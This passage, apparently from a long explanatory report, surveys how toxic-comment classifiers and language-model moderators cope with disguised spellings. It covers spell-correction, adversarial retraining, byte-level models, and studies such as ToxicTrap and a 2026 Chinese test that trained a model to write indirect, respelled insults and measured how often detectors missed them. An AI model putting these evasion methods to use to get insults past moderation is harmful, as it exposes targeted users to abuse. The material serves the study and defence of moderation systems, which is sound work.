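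A site can limit the damage from bad corrections by scoring both the original and the corrected version of a comment. If only the corrected version scores above the threshold, a moderator can look at the original before anyone removes it. If only the original scores above the threshold, the site can treat the comment as it would have without correction. Scoring both prevents a bad correction from hiding an insult, but it requires two scores for each changed comment and more work for moderators.

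### Delay and adaptation

The filter by Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano roughly doubled the processing time. Much of the increase may have been network delay, since their program called one web service for the correction and another for the score. Fixed rules on a site's own server can be very fast, and *DeBERTa-ConPara* describes the overhead of its rules as negligible. Having a large language model rewrite every comment would probably take longer and cost more. A site could use the model only for comments with unknown words, but it would then miss insults disguised as known words.

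People who see a score or a warning can also keep trying spellings until they find one that the corrector misses or changes into something harmless. The drop in word-recognition accuracy that Jones and colleagues measured gives some idea of what a determined search could achieve, but it came from a program that could alter every word. None of these studies followed real commenters after a site introduced a corrector. The closest evidence is from Instagram, where users invented more complex spellings after the company restricted certain tags.

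## Training classifiers on altered spellings

Developers can train a classifier to recognize altered spellings instead of correcting them first. This method, called adversarial training, uses altered texts that keep their original labels. The classifier then scores each comment as written, which avoids the risk of a corrector changing someone's name into an insult.

### The procedure

Adversarial training usually takes four steps:

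1. A program makes altered copies of the training texts, for example by swapping letters.
2. Each copy keeps the label that people gave the original. A copy of "You are an idiot" with two letters swapped still counts as toxic.
3. The developers train the classifier again on the originals and the copies together.
4. They test it on new texts, some altered in the same ways as the training copies and some in other ways.

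An altered copy of a training example should keep the original's label only if readers would judge both the same way. This is a safe assumption for "idiiot" but a riskier one for heavy alterations.

In the whole-word toy model, training on copies that contain "idiiot" might give that spelling its own vocabulary entry. A test on "idiiot" would then look like a complete success, but another misspelling of "idiot" would still become the unknown token.

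Tests on alterations missing from the training set matter more than tests on familiar ones, because no training set can contain every possible spelling. A classifier that has only memorised the altered spellings in its training set can do very well on those without improving on new ones.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, shows how much a classifier's measured performance can depend on which alterations it is tested on. The researchers trained one version of BERT only on text with inserted characters and another on the full range of alterations. The first version scored within 2.3 percentage points of the second on five related kinds of alteration and within 4.0 points on reordered text, but it was 19.8 points behind on lookalike letters from other alphabets. Training on one kind of misspelling evidently helped with similar kinds, but much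 less with lookalike letters, which are probably converted into quite different tokens before BERT processes them.

### Why harmless texts need altering too

If developers alter only the toxic texts, the classifier can learn that odd spelling is a sign of toxicity. Suppose the unknown token appears in 22% of the toxic training comments and 20% of the harmless ones. The ratio is 1.1, which gives the toy model's weight of +0.1. The developers then add a misspelled copy of every toxic comment, and the misspellings are too varied to get their own vocabulary entries. The token now appears in 61% of the toxic comments, so the ratio rises to about 3 and the weight to +1.1.

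If nothing else in the model changes, the toxicity score of "Thank you, Eilidh" rises from 0.13 to 0.29. Adding a misspelled copy of every harmless comment as well changes the shares to 61% and 60%, and the weight drops to almost zero.

This protects people with unusual names, but it also means the classifier is no better at catching misspellings that still reach it as the unknown token. It can only improve on spellings it can tell apart, either because they have their own vocabulary entries or because it works with pieces of words.

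### What retraining recovered in 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues retrained all seven of their hate speech classifiers. They added an altered copy of every training text, hateful or not, which doubled the training set. The table gives the F1 score on the hateful class for altered texts before and after retraining.

| Classifier and training data | Unaltered text | Typos | Numbers for letters | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed |
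|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| Character multilayer perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.76 |
| Word CNN+GRU, tweets A | 0.43 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.34 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Word CNN+GRU, tweets B | 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
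| Word CNN+GRU, tweets C | 0.69 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.08 → 0.63 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Word LSTM, tweets B | 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Word logistic regression, tweets A | 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Training on altered copies raised the collection B network's score on text with numbers in place of letters from 0.09 to 0.77, slightly above its score on unaltered text. The program always replaced a given letter with the same number, so every word had one altered form. If an insult appeared in the training texts, its altered form appeared in the copies, and the classifier could learn it like any other word. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a simple rule could also reverse such a fixed scheme.

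Recovery from typos was less complete. The score of the network trained on collection C rose from 0.23 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 on unaltered text. The program chose the letters to swap at random, and a word of *n* letters has (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/2 possible swaps if the first and last letters stay in place, which gives 3 for "idiot", 6 for "stupid" and 45 for a word of twelve letters. If every swap is equally likely and the word occurs ten times in the training copies, the chance that those copies include the swap used in a test text is about 98% for "idiot", 84% for "stupid" and 20% for the long word. The real program favoured letters near the middle of the word and close to each other, which improves the odds for long words, but they are still harder to cover.

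Gröndahl and colleagues expected retraining to do little against inserted spaces, because a comment can be split in so many ways. It worked better than they expected, perhaps because the classifier only has to recognise the pieces of the insult, not the whole comment, and a single space can split "idiot" in only four places.

Retraining did not help the word-based classifiers when the program removed all the spaces. Each altered training comment became a single word, which could help only if someone posted exactly the same comment again. The two character-based classifiers recovered completely because they could still learn from most of the letter sequences within words.

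For most of these classifiers, a spell-checker worked about as well against typos as retraining did. The main exception was Collection C, where retraining recovered nearly twice as much of the lost performance as the spell-checker did. A spell-checker needs no new training, but retraining can also teach a classifier slang that no dictionary contains.

These results come from the easier kind of test, since each classifier was tested on the same kind of alteration it had trained on. The harmless test texts stayed unaltered, so the F1 scores also don't measure how often the retrained classifiers would flag a harmless comment with a typo.

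### Retraining against a program that searches

In a harder test, a program searches for new weaknesses after the classifier has been trained on the old ones. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) used a program called ToxicTrap for this in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. ToxicTrap replaces each word of a toxic text in turn with the unknown token to find which words most affect the classifier's output. It then alters those words one at a time until the classifier labels the text harmless or the program reaches its limits.

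ToxicTrap can misspell a word, put in lookalike letters or choose a synonym. Most of its effect comes from the synonyms. In the paper's leading example, replacing "idiot" in "The village idiot" with another, correctly spelled insult lowered the toxicity score from 92.8% to below 0.1%.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The program attacked only toxic texts that the classifier had labelled correctly to begin with.

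| Classifier | Synonyms only | Synonyms and spelling changes | Both, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or harmless | 96.8% | 99.3% | 60.3% |
| Wikipedia comments, several kinds of toxicity | 95.9% | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| Tweets, harmless, offensive or hateful | 66.7% | 72.2% | 11.2% |

Adding spelling changes to the synonyms raised the success rate by only 3 to 6 points. The synonyms had left little room for improvement on the Wikipedia comments, and the comparison has no row for spelling changes alone, so the small increase doesn't show that misspellings are weak. But it does mean that the gains from retraining can't be credited to better handling of misspellings.

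Synonyms also make it riskier to keep a text's original label. One version of the program used a language model to suggest replacements, and in one tweet it replaced an insult with "child". The classifier rated the result harmless, which seems correct, but the experiment counted it as a successful attack. If developers add such a text to the training set as toxic, they train the classifier on a wrong label, which rarely happens with misspelled insults.

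Retraining helped far more on tweets than on Wikipedia comments, where most attacks still succeeded. This may be because Wikipedia comments are longer and give the attacking program more words to try, though the datasets and classifiers also differ in other ways. Even on Wikipedia comments, attacks needed more queries after retraining. The average rose from 48 to 104 for the classifier that only separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

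After retraining, the altered texts also differed more from the originals. On tweets, the average share of altered words rose from 19% to 33%. It is unclear why both figures exceed the 10% limit that Bespalov and colleagues describe. With a third of the words altered, some of the texts that still evade the classifier may strike readers as confusing or no longer toxic, which the success rate alone doesn't measure.

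Bespalov and colleagues also retrained the tweet classifier on examples from five other attack programs, so that ToxicTrap was "unseen". ToxicTrap's success rate fell to 6.1%, lower than after training on its own examples. The five programs included versions of TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which insert, delete and swap letters, and others that choose synonyms. ToxicTrap makes similar kinds of changes, so the result is limited evidence of protection against new alterations. The researchers suggest that shared patterns may explain it.

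### The cost on ordinary text

Training on examples from the five programs made the tweet classifier worse on unaltered tweets. Its F1, averaged over the three classes, fell from 0.73 to 0.69, and its average recall fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Training on ToxicTrap alone left both about the same. All the added examples began as toxic tweets, so it would have been useful to also misspell harmless tweets and count how many the classifier flagged.

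Training a classifier on altered text can make it noticeably less accurate on ordinary comments. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports an experiment in which BERT was trained on one altered text for every three unaltered ones. Its accuracy on texts designed to fool it rose from 0% to 65.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary comments from a Jigsaw dataset fell from 94.9% to 88.7%. That is about 61 more mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary comments, which outweighs the benefit for a site where few people disguise their insults. Switching off two of the network's attention heads (components that relate words to each other) gave almost the same protection and left accuracy on ordinary comments at 94.7%. On the ToxiGen dataset, however, retraining worked much better than switching off heads.

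*Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) found that training on altered text only slightly reduced performance on ordinary text, but it replaced words with other words and did not test misspellings. The loss seems to depend on the data and on how many altered texts the developers add, so a site would need to measure it on its own comments.

### KOTOX and the kinds of alteration that stay difficult

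Lee and colleagues found that training on altered spellings did not reduce performance on ordinary Korean text. Their dataset, KOTOX, pairs toxic sentences with neutral ones and alters both by the same rules, so a classifier can't rely on odd spelling as a sign of toxicity. They started with 2,294 pairs and made three altered versions of each.

They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, on different versions of the data and measured its F1 score.

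| Training text | F1 on unaltered text | F1 on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| None from this dataset | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Unaltered | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Altered | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Training on ordinary text greatly improved the classifier's performance on ordinary text but slightly worsened it on altered text, so more labelled data of the usual kind would not have solved the problem. Training on altered text raised F1 on similar text from 0.54 to 0.90. Part of this gain may come from the amount of training data, because there are three altered versions of each original.

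Two classifiers built mainly for English improved less on altered text. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on Reddit posts, reached 0.72 after training on KOTOX. Lee and colleagues used it to compare the five kinds of alteration, and report the share of sentences that it got wrong:

| Kind of alteration | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Similar sounds | 0.27 |
| Similar appearance | 0.29 |
| Words written in other scripts or borrowed from other languages | 0.29 |
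| Reordered syllables and changed spacing | 0.35 |
| Added symbols and emojis | 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that changes to sentence structure are harder for the classifier than changes to individual characters. This fits the 2018 results on spacing, but the evidence is fairly weak because every test sentence contains at least two kinds of alteration. For example, an error caused by moved syllables also counts against any sound change in the same sentence. This mixing probably makes the differences between the kinds look smaller than they are, and it could also distort their ranking by difficulty.

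The training and test sentences also came from the same rules. Lee and colleagues collected 144 altered reviews written by real people, but used them to test whether language models could restore the text, not whether a classifier could detect toxicity. Restoration was generally harder on these reviews than on the dataset's own sentences.

The Polish classifier by Górski and colleagues allows a rough comparison between alterations used in training and those that were not. Its training data included lookalike letters, numbers in place of letters and missing accents. When the input was not corrected, those three alterations lowered its F1 by an average of 0.04. Inserted spaces and repeated characters, which were not among the training alterations, lowered it by an average of 0.14. Lookalike letters and numbers were still among the main causes of error in a Polish version of *HateCheck*, so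 training did not remove the problem even for the alterations it covered. The classifier scored only 0.41 on that test's hateful sentences with inserted spaces.

### When new alterations keep arriving

Developers rarely know all the alterations in advance. They may train a classifier on swapped letters, and commenters may then start using lookalike characters. Training on the lookalikes alone can overwrite what the classifier learned about swaps, which researchers call forgetting.

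Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, built a dataset for studying this problem. DynEscape contains comments from a Jigsaw dataset, altered in nine ways:

- Five change the letters of a word by inserting symbols, repeating letters, swapping them, removing them or replacing them with lookalikes.
- One covers part of a word with symbols.
- One replaces words and phrases with abbreviations or slang.
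- Two leave the words alone and add text in front, either distracting words or an introduction by a supposed expert.

Each kind of alteration has 2,584 texts for training, 430 for validation and 1,294 for testing. Half of the original comments were harmless, and the researchers altered these in the same way as the toxic ones. They kept only texts that had got past a classifier, so DynEscape is deliberately difficult. Perspective's accuracy was 64.7% on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

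The researchers first trained a separate BERT classifier on each kind of alteration. Each classifier did well on the kind it was trained on and worse on almost all the others, often no better than guessing. They then compared ways of updating a single classifier as it was given the nine kinds one after another, in four different orders.

Their own method, ContiGuard, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, reads the altered comment and writes notes on its probable meaning and any signs of toxicity.
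2. BERT turns the comment and the notes into two rows of numbers, *x* and *a*. The program combines them as (*x* + *wa*) / (1 + *w*), where *w* depends on how much the two rows differ.
3. The program looks for numbers in the combined row that push the outputs for "toxic" and "harmless" in the same direction, and so do little to separate the two. It trains the classifier to give no preference to either label on the basis of these numbers alone.
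4. It reverses the sign of the whole row and trains the classifier to give the right label anyway, which is meant to make the decision less dependent on incidental features.
5. When a new kind of alteration arrives, the program mixes in a few stored examples of earlier kinds. It also trains the updated classifier to represent them much as the old one did.

Because *w* lies between 0 and 1, the notes can count as much as the comment itself but never more.

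| Method | Average accuracy after all nine kinds |
|---|---|
| Training on each kind in turn | 78.3% |
| Best of eight earlier methods for learning in sequence | 81.0% |
| Training on all the data together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |

The classifier that simply trained on each kind of alteration in turn showed clear forgetting. Its average accuracy was 84.6% after two kinds and 76.5% after three. Its final accuracy ranged from 74.1% to 80.5%, depending on the order of the kinds. ContiGuard stayed between 84.9% and 89.3% throughout.

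The notes account for more than half of ContiGuard's advantage over training on each kind of altered spelling in turn. They probably help because an insult with inserted symbols and the same insult with lookalike letters can produce similar notes. In one example, the system without notes caught an insult written with lookalike letters, then missed it after training on inserted characters. With notes, it caught the insult both times.

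The result for training on all the data together is arguably the most useful for a site. This method scores only 0.6 points below ContiGuard, apparently without any notes, and well above ContiGuard without notes. A site that keeps its old training texts can add the new ones and retrain on everything, which avoids most of the forgetting. Learning in sequence is more attractive if retraining is too expensive or the site has to delete old comments.

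Neither approach protects a site from a new alteration before moderators have noticed examples of it. Once they have, a program can apply the alteration to existing comments to produce thousands of labelled copies.

Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on *NoisyHate*, Ye and colleagues' collection of human-written alterations. It did better there than on DynEscape, probably because people's alterations are milder than the program's. Training on only 20% to 60% of DynEscape improved the results on *NoisyHate* further. The researchers think the full training set fitted the classifier too closely to extreme alterations, which made it worse at recognising the spellings people actually use.

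## Classifiers that read characters or bytes, and language models as moderators

Retraining helps a classifier only with spellings it can tell apart, and a classifier with a fixed vocabulary cannot distinguish many spellings. Jigsaw's engineers responded by building a model with no vocabulary, which Lees and colleagues described in 2022. Other researchers have since tried asking large language models whether a comment is toxic.

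### From bytes to a score

Jigsaw's model takes in a comment as bytes and processes it in seven steps:

1. It replaces each byte with a vector, a row of 512 numbers from a table. Training sets these numbers.
2. It mixes some information from the neighbouring bytes into each vector.
3. It cuts the comment into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and pools the vectors in each block into one.
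4. It calculates a score for each block from that block's vector.
5. At each position in the comment, it turns the scores of the four blocks that cover the position into weights that add up to 1.
6. It multiplies the four block vectors by their weights and adds them together, which leaves one vector per position.
7. It averages groups of neighbouring vectors, which halves the length, and passes the result to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT and most language models. The transformer's output becomes the toxicity score.

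The fifth step uses a function called softmax. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the scores of the four blocks at a position, the block of length *b* gets the weight

*e*<sup>*p<sub>b</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*p*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*p*<sub>3</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*p*<sub>4</sub></sup>)

If the blocks that cover the second "i" in "idiot" score 0, 1, 2 and 1, their weights are 7%, 20%, 53% and 20%, so the three-byte block "idi" supplies about half of the vector at that position.

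BERT's tokenizer splits words by a rule fixed before training. In Jigsaw's model, training adjusts the block scores along with the other parameters, so the model can learn which groupings of letters help it recognise toxic comments.

Blocks of the same length don't overlap, so an extra letter moves the boundaries of the blocks after it. The table shows this for a word entered alone.

| Block length | "idiot" | "idiiot" |
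|---|---|---|
| 1 | i, d, i, o, t | i, d, i, i, o, t |
| 2 | id, io, t | id, ii, ot |
| 3 | idi, ot | idi, iot |
| 4 | idio, t | idii, ot |

The mixing in the second step partly makes up for this, because each byte's vector already contains some information about its neighbours when the model cuts the text into blocks.

### Why a spelling can still be unfamiliar

A byte-level classifier's embedding table has a row for every byte, so no spelling is out of vocabulary. But nothing in the design links "idiiot" to "idiot", so the model has to learn that connection from text.

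Lees and colleagues first trained the model on an equal mixture of multilingual web pages and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, mostly from online forums. They hid 15% of the text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. They then trained it to predict toxicity using 38 million records, most of them in English.

Forum comments contain many misspelled insults, often in the same kinds of sentences as the standard spellings, which gives the model a chance to learn that they mean the same thing. It has far fewer chances to learn a spelling that hardly anyone has used. Lookalike letters from other alphabets are probably harder still, since each takes two or more bytes, none of which matches the byte of the letter it resembles.

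### The obfuscation test

Lees and colleagues tested the model on English news comments from the Civil Comments collection. They listed readable substitutes for every letter of the alphabet. A program then replaced letters with these substitutes at fixed rates from 0% to 50%, in steps of 10 points. It could also delete vowels or cover them with a symbol.

These are heavy alterations. A five-letter word has a 59% chance of staying intact at a rate of 10%, a 17% chance at 30%, and a 3% chance at 50%. A commenter who disguises one insult changes much less of the text. Lees and colleagues say they wanted a controlled and difficult comparison between models and did not try to imitate what people do.

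Lees and colleagues compared the byte-level model with the existing version of Perspective and two models that use subword tokens. All four did about equally well on unaltered comments. The byte-level model had the highest AUC-ROC at every rate of alteration above zero, but all four got worse as the rate rose. The researchers had expected this decline because the models had rarely seen altered text in training.

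One of the subword models, a version of BERT, was trained on the same private collection of comments and had a 200,000-entry vocabulary built from it. It still performed worse than the byte-level model on altered text. Familiarity with forum language therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, and how the model processes text probably matters.

The researchers then trained two of the models further on comments with 30% of the letters altered. The byte-level model recovered fully, to an AUC-ROC of 86.0 (0.860 on the usual scale). The subword model, mT5-small, recovered most of its loss and reached 84.5, only 1.5 points below the byte-level model and 2.1 points below its own score on unaltered comments before this training.

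An AUC-ROC figure does not show a site how many altered insults would stay above a threshold of 0.8. The researchers also ran the altered-spelling test on a version with 102 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while Jigsaw put one with 268 million into service. The larger version did better in most of the other tests, so it may well have handled altered spellings better too, but the paper does not report that result.

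The table gives AUC-ROC scores for the tests on other kinds of text, which show where the new design helped most. "Veiled toxicity" means subtle abuse, such as condescending remarks. The models had extra training for that test.

| Text | Earlier Perspective | Subword model (mT5-base) | Larger byte-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English comments sent to Perspective | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Comments that mix languages | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.902 |
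| Veiled toxicity in English | not tested | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The three scored almost the same on ordinary English, and the version of BERT trained on forum comments scored slightly higher than any of them, at 0.982. The gains came mostly in other languages and in mixed text, which the earlier Perspective handled poorly because it had a separate model for each language. Reading bytes made no difference on veiled toxicity, where both models scored not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

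### Which languages got the new model

On 9 December 2021 Jigsaw launched Perspective in ten new languages, using the larger byte-level model for all of them. The languages were Arabic, simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters), Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish.

The launch left English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish on their existing models, although an appendix to the paper lists Russian among the languages on the new model, so Russian's status is unclear. Developers could get byte-level scores for English by requesting a separate, experimental score. English-language sites that used the standard toxicity score gained nothing from the launch, even though the obfuscation test had used English comments.

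Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages over time. On its research page, Jigsaw later described the byte-level model as the one "used in PerspectiveAPI" without naming any languages, and it added Swedish to its list of supported languages, bringing the total to 18. Piedras and colleagues treated the English version they tested for their 2023 paper as the byte-level model, so English had probably moved by then. Jigsaw published no version numbers, so it is hard to be more exact.

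The 2018 re-test and the *HateCheck* results from December 2020 came before the byte-level model launched, so they are not evidence about it. The most relevant later figure is probably Perspective's 64.7% accuracy on DynEscape, though that collection was deliberately difficult and not all of its alterations were misspellings.

### Asking a language model

A site can use a large language model as a moderator without training it. It sends the model a definition of toxicity and a comment, and asks for an answer such as "safe" or "unsafe". Some developers also publish models made for this job, called guard models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are two that anyone can download.

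Hartmann and colleagues see an advantage in guard models because a site can write its own policy into the instructions instead of accepting Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. But whoever writes the instructions then decides what counts as toxic, so two sites with the same model may get different answers for the same comment. People rarely keep careful records of changes to instructions, so results can become as hard to repeat as Perspective's were. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the instructions and settings they used.

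Most language models read text as subword tokens, so a misspelled insult is split into unusual fragments. But their training includes so much casual writing that they can often identify the intended word. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) describes a check in which researchers asked several models for the standard form of unconventional spellings. Most models got every one right, and only Gemma 2-2b, a small Google model, got fewer than 90% right.

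That check was easier than moderation because the model was told that the spelling was unusual and only had to give the standard form. A moderator has to notice the altered word in a whole comment and then judge how it is used. Misspellings can interfere with that judgment even if the model could have restored the word when asked. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that errors as small as "libarary" for "library" noticeably lower the accuracy of small and large models on other tasks, though larger models hold up somewhat better.

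In the most encouraging English result, from Fillies and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini still detected over 80% of false statements about COVID-19 that contained heavily respelled words. The figure may not hold for insults, which are shorter and often depend on a single altered word for all their hostility.

Comparisons on ordinary toxic text also tend to favour language models. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on keeping toxic examples out of chatbot training data, describes a classifier that uses the tendency of Meta's chatbot model LLaMA-2-Chat to refuse toxic requests. It had an average F1 of 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective at a threshold of 0.5. The 90.3% is for the best of the versions the researchers built, whereas they used the two services unmodified. They did not alter any spellings for this comparison, and they expect performance to decline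 as toxic language changes.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested how much the definition of hate speech in a model's instructions matters. They collected 20 definitions, most from earlier research and two written by chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack and its possible consequences. They recombined these elements into new definitions of varying detail and gave them to three fairly small open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5. One of their three test sets, *HateCheck*, includes sentences with altered spelling.

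Changing the definition changed the results, but no definition was best for every model. A more detailed definition sometimes reduced the number of hateful texts missed and sometimes mainly reduced the number of harmless texts flagged. Mistral refused to answer so often that the researchers had to use software that forces an answer in a fixed format. A site would need something similar, because a refusal doesn't settle whether to remove a post. The results may also overstate how well two of the models perform, since Flan-T5 is the only one that was certainly not trained on the test sets.

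Test sets for other languages now routinely include altered spellings. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version of *HateCheck* for Southeast Asia, has tests in Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese in which letters are missing or replaced by numbers, and further tests in Singlish and Mandarin with systematically altered text.

Misspellings are only one way that people and software can come to interpret the same text differently. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that thirteen moderation systems detected less than 1% of texts that used visual presentation to convey harmful content, while over 86% of human readers recognised it.

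### A Chinese test with current models

The most detailed recent test of language models as moderators is in Chinese. Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, published in May 2026, tested seven detectors:

- the commercial moderation services of Tencent and Baidu
- three closed language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro
- two open language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B.

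The researchers wanted to separate the difficulty of insults that only hint at their meaning from that of insults with altered spelling. They trained a language model to write hostile replies to online discussions and collected replies at three stages. At the first stage, the replies resembled the toxic posts in the model's training data. They then trained the model further to express the hostility indirectly, with fewer obviously abusive words. Finally, separate small models altered a few characters in each indirect reply.

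A detector's miss counted only if the reply was really toxic. The success rate was

toxic replies that the detector called safe / all replies that an independent judge found toxic

This judge was separate from the model that had guided the training, and the researchers also checked the replies by hand. The check was necessary because in a side experiment, where they rewarded the writing model only for getting past a detector, just 9.6% of its output was toxic. Without such a check, a study would have counted the rest, much of it irrelevant or meaningless, as successful evasions.

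The table shows the share of toxic replies that each detector missed.

| Detector | First stage | More indirect | More indirect, then respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 84.1% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Baidu | 83.7% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
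| Average | 59.5% | 68.4% | 69.5% |

The average rose by 10.0 points, of which 8.9 came from making the insults more indirect and 1.1 from altering the characters.

The researchers used four kinds of alteration: characters that sound alike, characters in a different order, traditional characters mixed with simplified ones, and emojis in place of words. Averaged over GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the altered replies evaded detection at rates from 63.6% to 68.1%. The same four detectors had already missed 64.1% of the indirect replies in standard spelling, so the alterations themselves changed the rate by between −0.5 and +4.0 points.

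A clumsier attempt at respelling even made the insults easier to catch. When the researchers used a small model without special training to respell the replies, GPT, Claude and Qwen missed an average of 45.4% of the altered replies, compared with 59.1% of the originals. Perhaps the detectors flagged the text because it was odd, or the small model often added something that made the insult more obvious.

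The detectors had already missed most of the replies before they were respelled, so respelling had less room to make detection worse, and the results do not show that altered spelling hardly matters to language models. A better test would respell open insults that the detectors normally catch, which this study did not do. Chinese sound-alikes and traditional characters are also ordinary characters that a language model handles well, so they are not really out of vocabulary, and the results may be weak evidence about misspellings such as "idiiot".

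The alterations also made the replies less readable. On a scale from 1 to 5, three annotators rated the naturalness of the replies at 4.20 before respelling and 3.59 afterwards. Harmfulness fell slightly, from 4.15 to 3.97. In one of the paper's examples, a sound-alike turned "female student" into "a student surnamed Lü", so a reader who doesn't spot the substitution misses the remark's point about women.

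The high failure rates in the first column have other likely causes. The detectors received each reply by itself, while the human annotators also considered the discussion it answered, and some replies may be recognisably hostile only in that context. The detectors also missed an average of 52% to 60% of undisguised toxic posts in each of five public Chinese collections.

The main test contained no harmless replies, so a detector that labeled everything unsafe would have scored perfectly. Qwen and DeepSeek missed the fewest insults, but they may also be more likely to flag harmless text. Larger models were not reliably better. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the 14-billion-parameter version missed the most respelled replies (65.1%), and the 32-billion version missed 51.0%, more than the 8-billion version.

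### Insults with no insulting word

Kang, Lu and colleagues give a mild example of an indirect insult: "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain." In the toy model, each word has a weight of 0, so the sentence scores 0.12, the same as "You are an engineer". None of the words is offensive or misspelled, so a spell-checker has nothing to correct, and seeing every letter doesn't help a byte-level model.

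People often disguise an insult this way without trying to evade detection, since sarcasm is an ordinary form of hostility. The Chinese researchers sorted replies by the intent of the original post. At the first stage, GPT-5.4 missed 44% of the replies based on direct attacks and 60% of those based on sarcasm. After the replies became more indirect, it missed 51% and 83%, respectively.

Detailed instructions may help somewhat. Melis and colleagues found that more detailed definitions improved their models' results on implicit hate, which requires finer distinctions. One of their definitions explicitly included hate speech expressed through irony, stereotypes or coded language.

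Evidence is mixed on whether seeing the conversation around a text helps a detector. Perspective scored each text in isolation, and Hartmann and colleagues say a successor should take into account who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. According to Jigsaw's summary of a study it published in 2020, seeing the preceding comment changed people's judgments of a significant number of comments, but giving it to classifiers did not seem to make them more accurate. That result may no longer hold, because current language models can use long passages of text much better than the classifiers of that time. Collecting more information about who is speaking to whom also reduces privacy, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge.

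Training on indirect insults is another option. Kang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on toxic replies from their own writing model, together with harmless posts from public collections. It classified 92.0% of the texts in five public test sets correctly, compared with 90.8% for the same model trained on a mixture of the five collections' own training data. The improvement is small, and the model trained on the mixture did better on two of the five sets. A third of the test texts were harmless, so the model can't have scored 92.0% by flagging everything. The researchers do not report how it performed on the respelled replies from their main test.

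### Cost and delay

Perspective was free and usually responded in about 100 milliseconds, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The larger byte-level model had a median response time of about 200 milliseconds when Jigsaw launched it. In a load test, the smaller version had a median of 45 milliseconds while handling 1,000 requests a second on a single chip. Much of that speed came from halving the length of the text and leaving out the part of the network that generates text, which a classifier does not need.

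Perspective's 500 million requests a day come to about 5,800 a second, so six such chips could have handled the average load with the smaller model, though not the busiest hours. A language model with 8 billion parameters, like Qwen3-8B, is about 80 times as large. But it divides a comment into fewer pieces, since a token usually covers several letters, so it might need only about 40 times as much computation per comment. Processing the instructions that accompany each comment adds to this, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers takes longer still.

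A service for thousands of sites would notice that difference, but a single site might not. If a language model takes one second per comment, a site with 10,000 comments a day needs less than three hours of processing. If the site warns people before it publishes their comments, they have to wait for the model's answer, so the delay could matter more than the cost.

Large sites could reserve the language model for comments that a classifier that costs less to run finds doubtful, but a misspelled insult with a very low score would then never reach the model, just as it would never reach a human reviewer. Also sending the model a random sample of low-scoring comments would help a site see what the classifier misses.

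Another way to save money is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Jigsaw's researchers found that models distilled from large language models often have weaknesses that overall accuracy does not reveal, especially bias related to people's identity. A site that uses distillation would need to test the small model separately on harmless comments that name a group and on misspelled insults, even if the large model did well on both.
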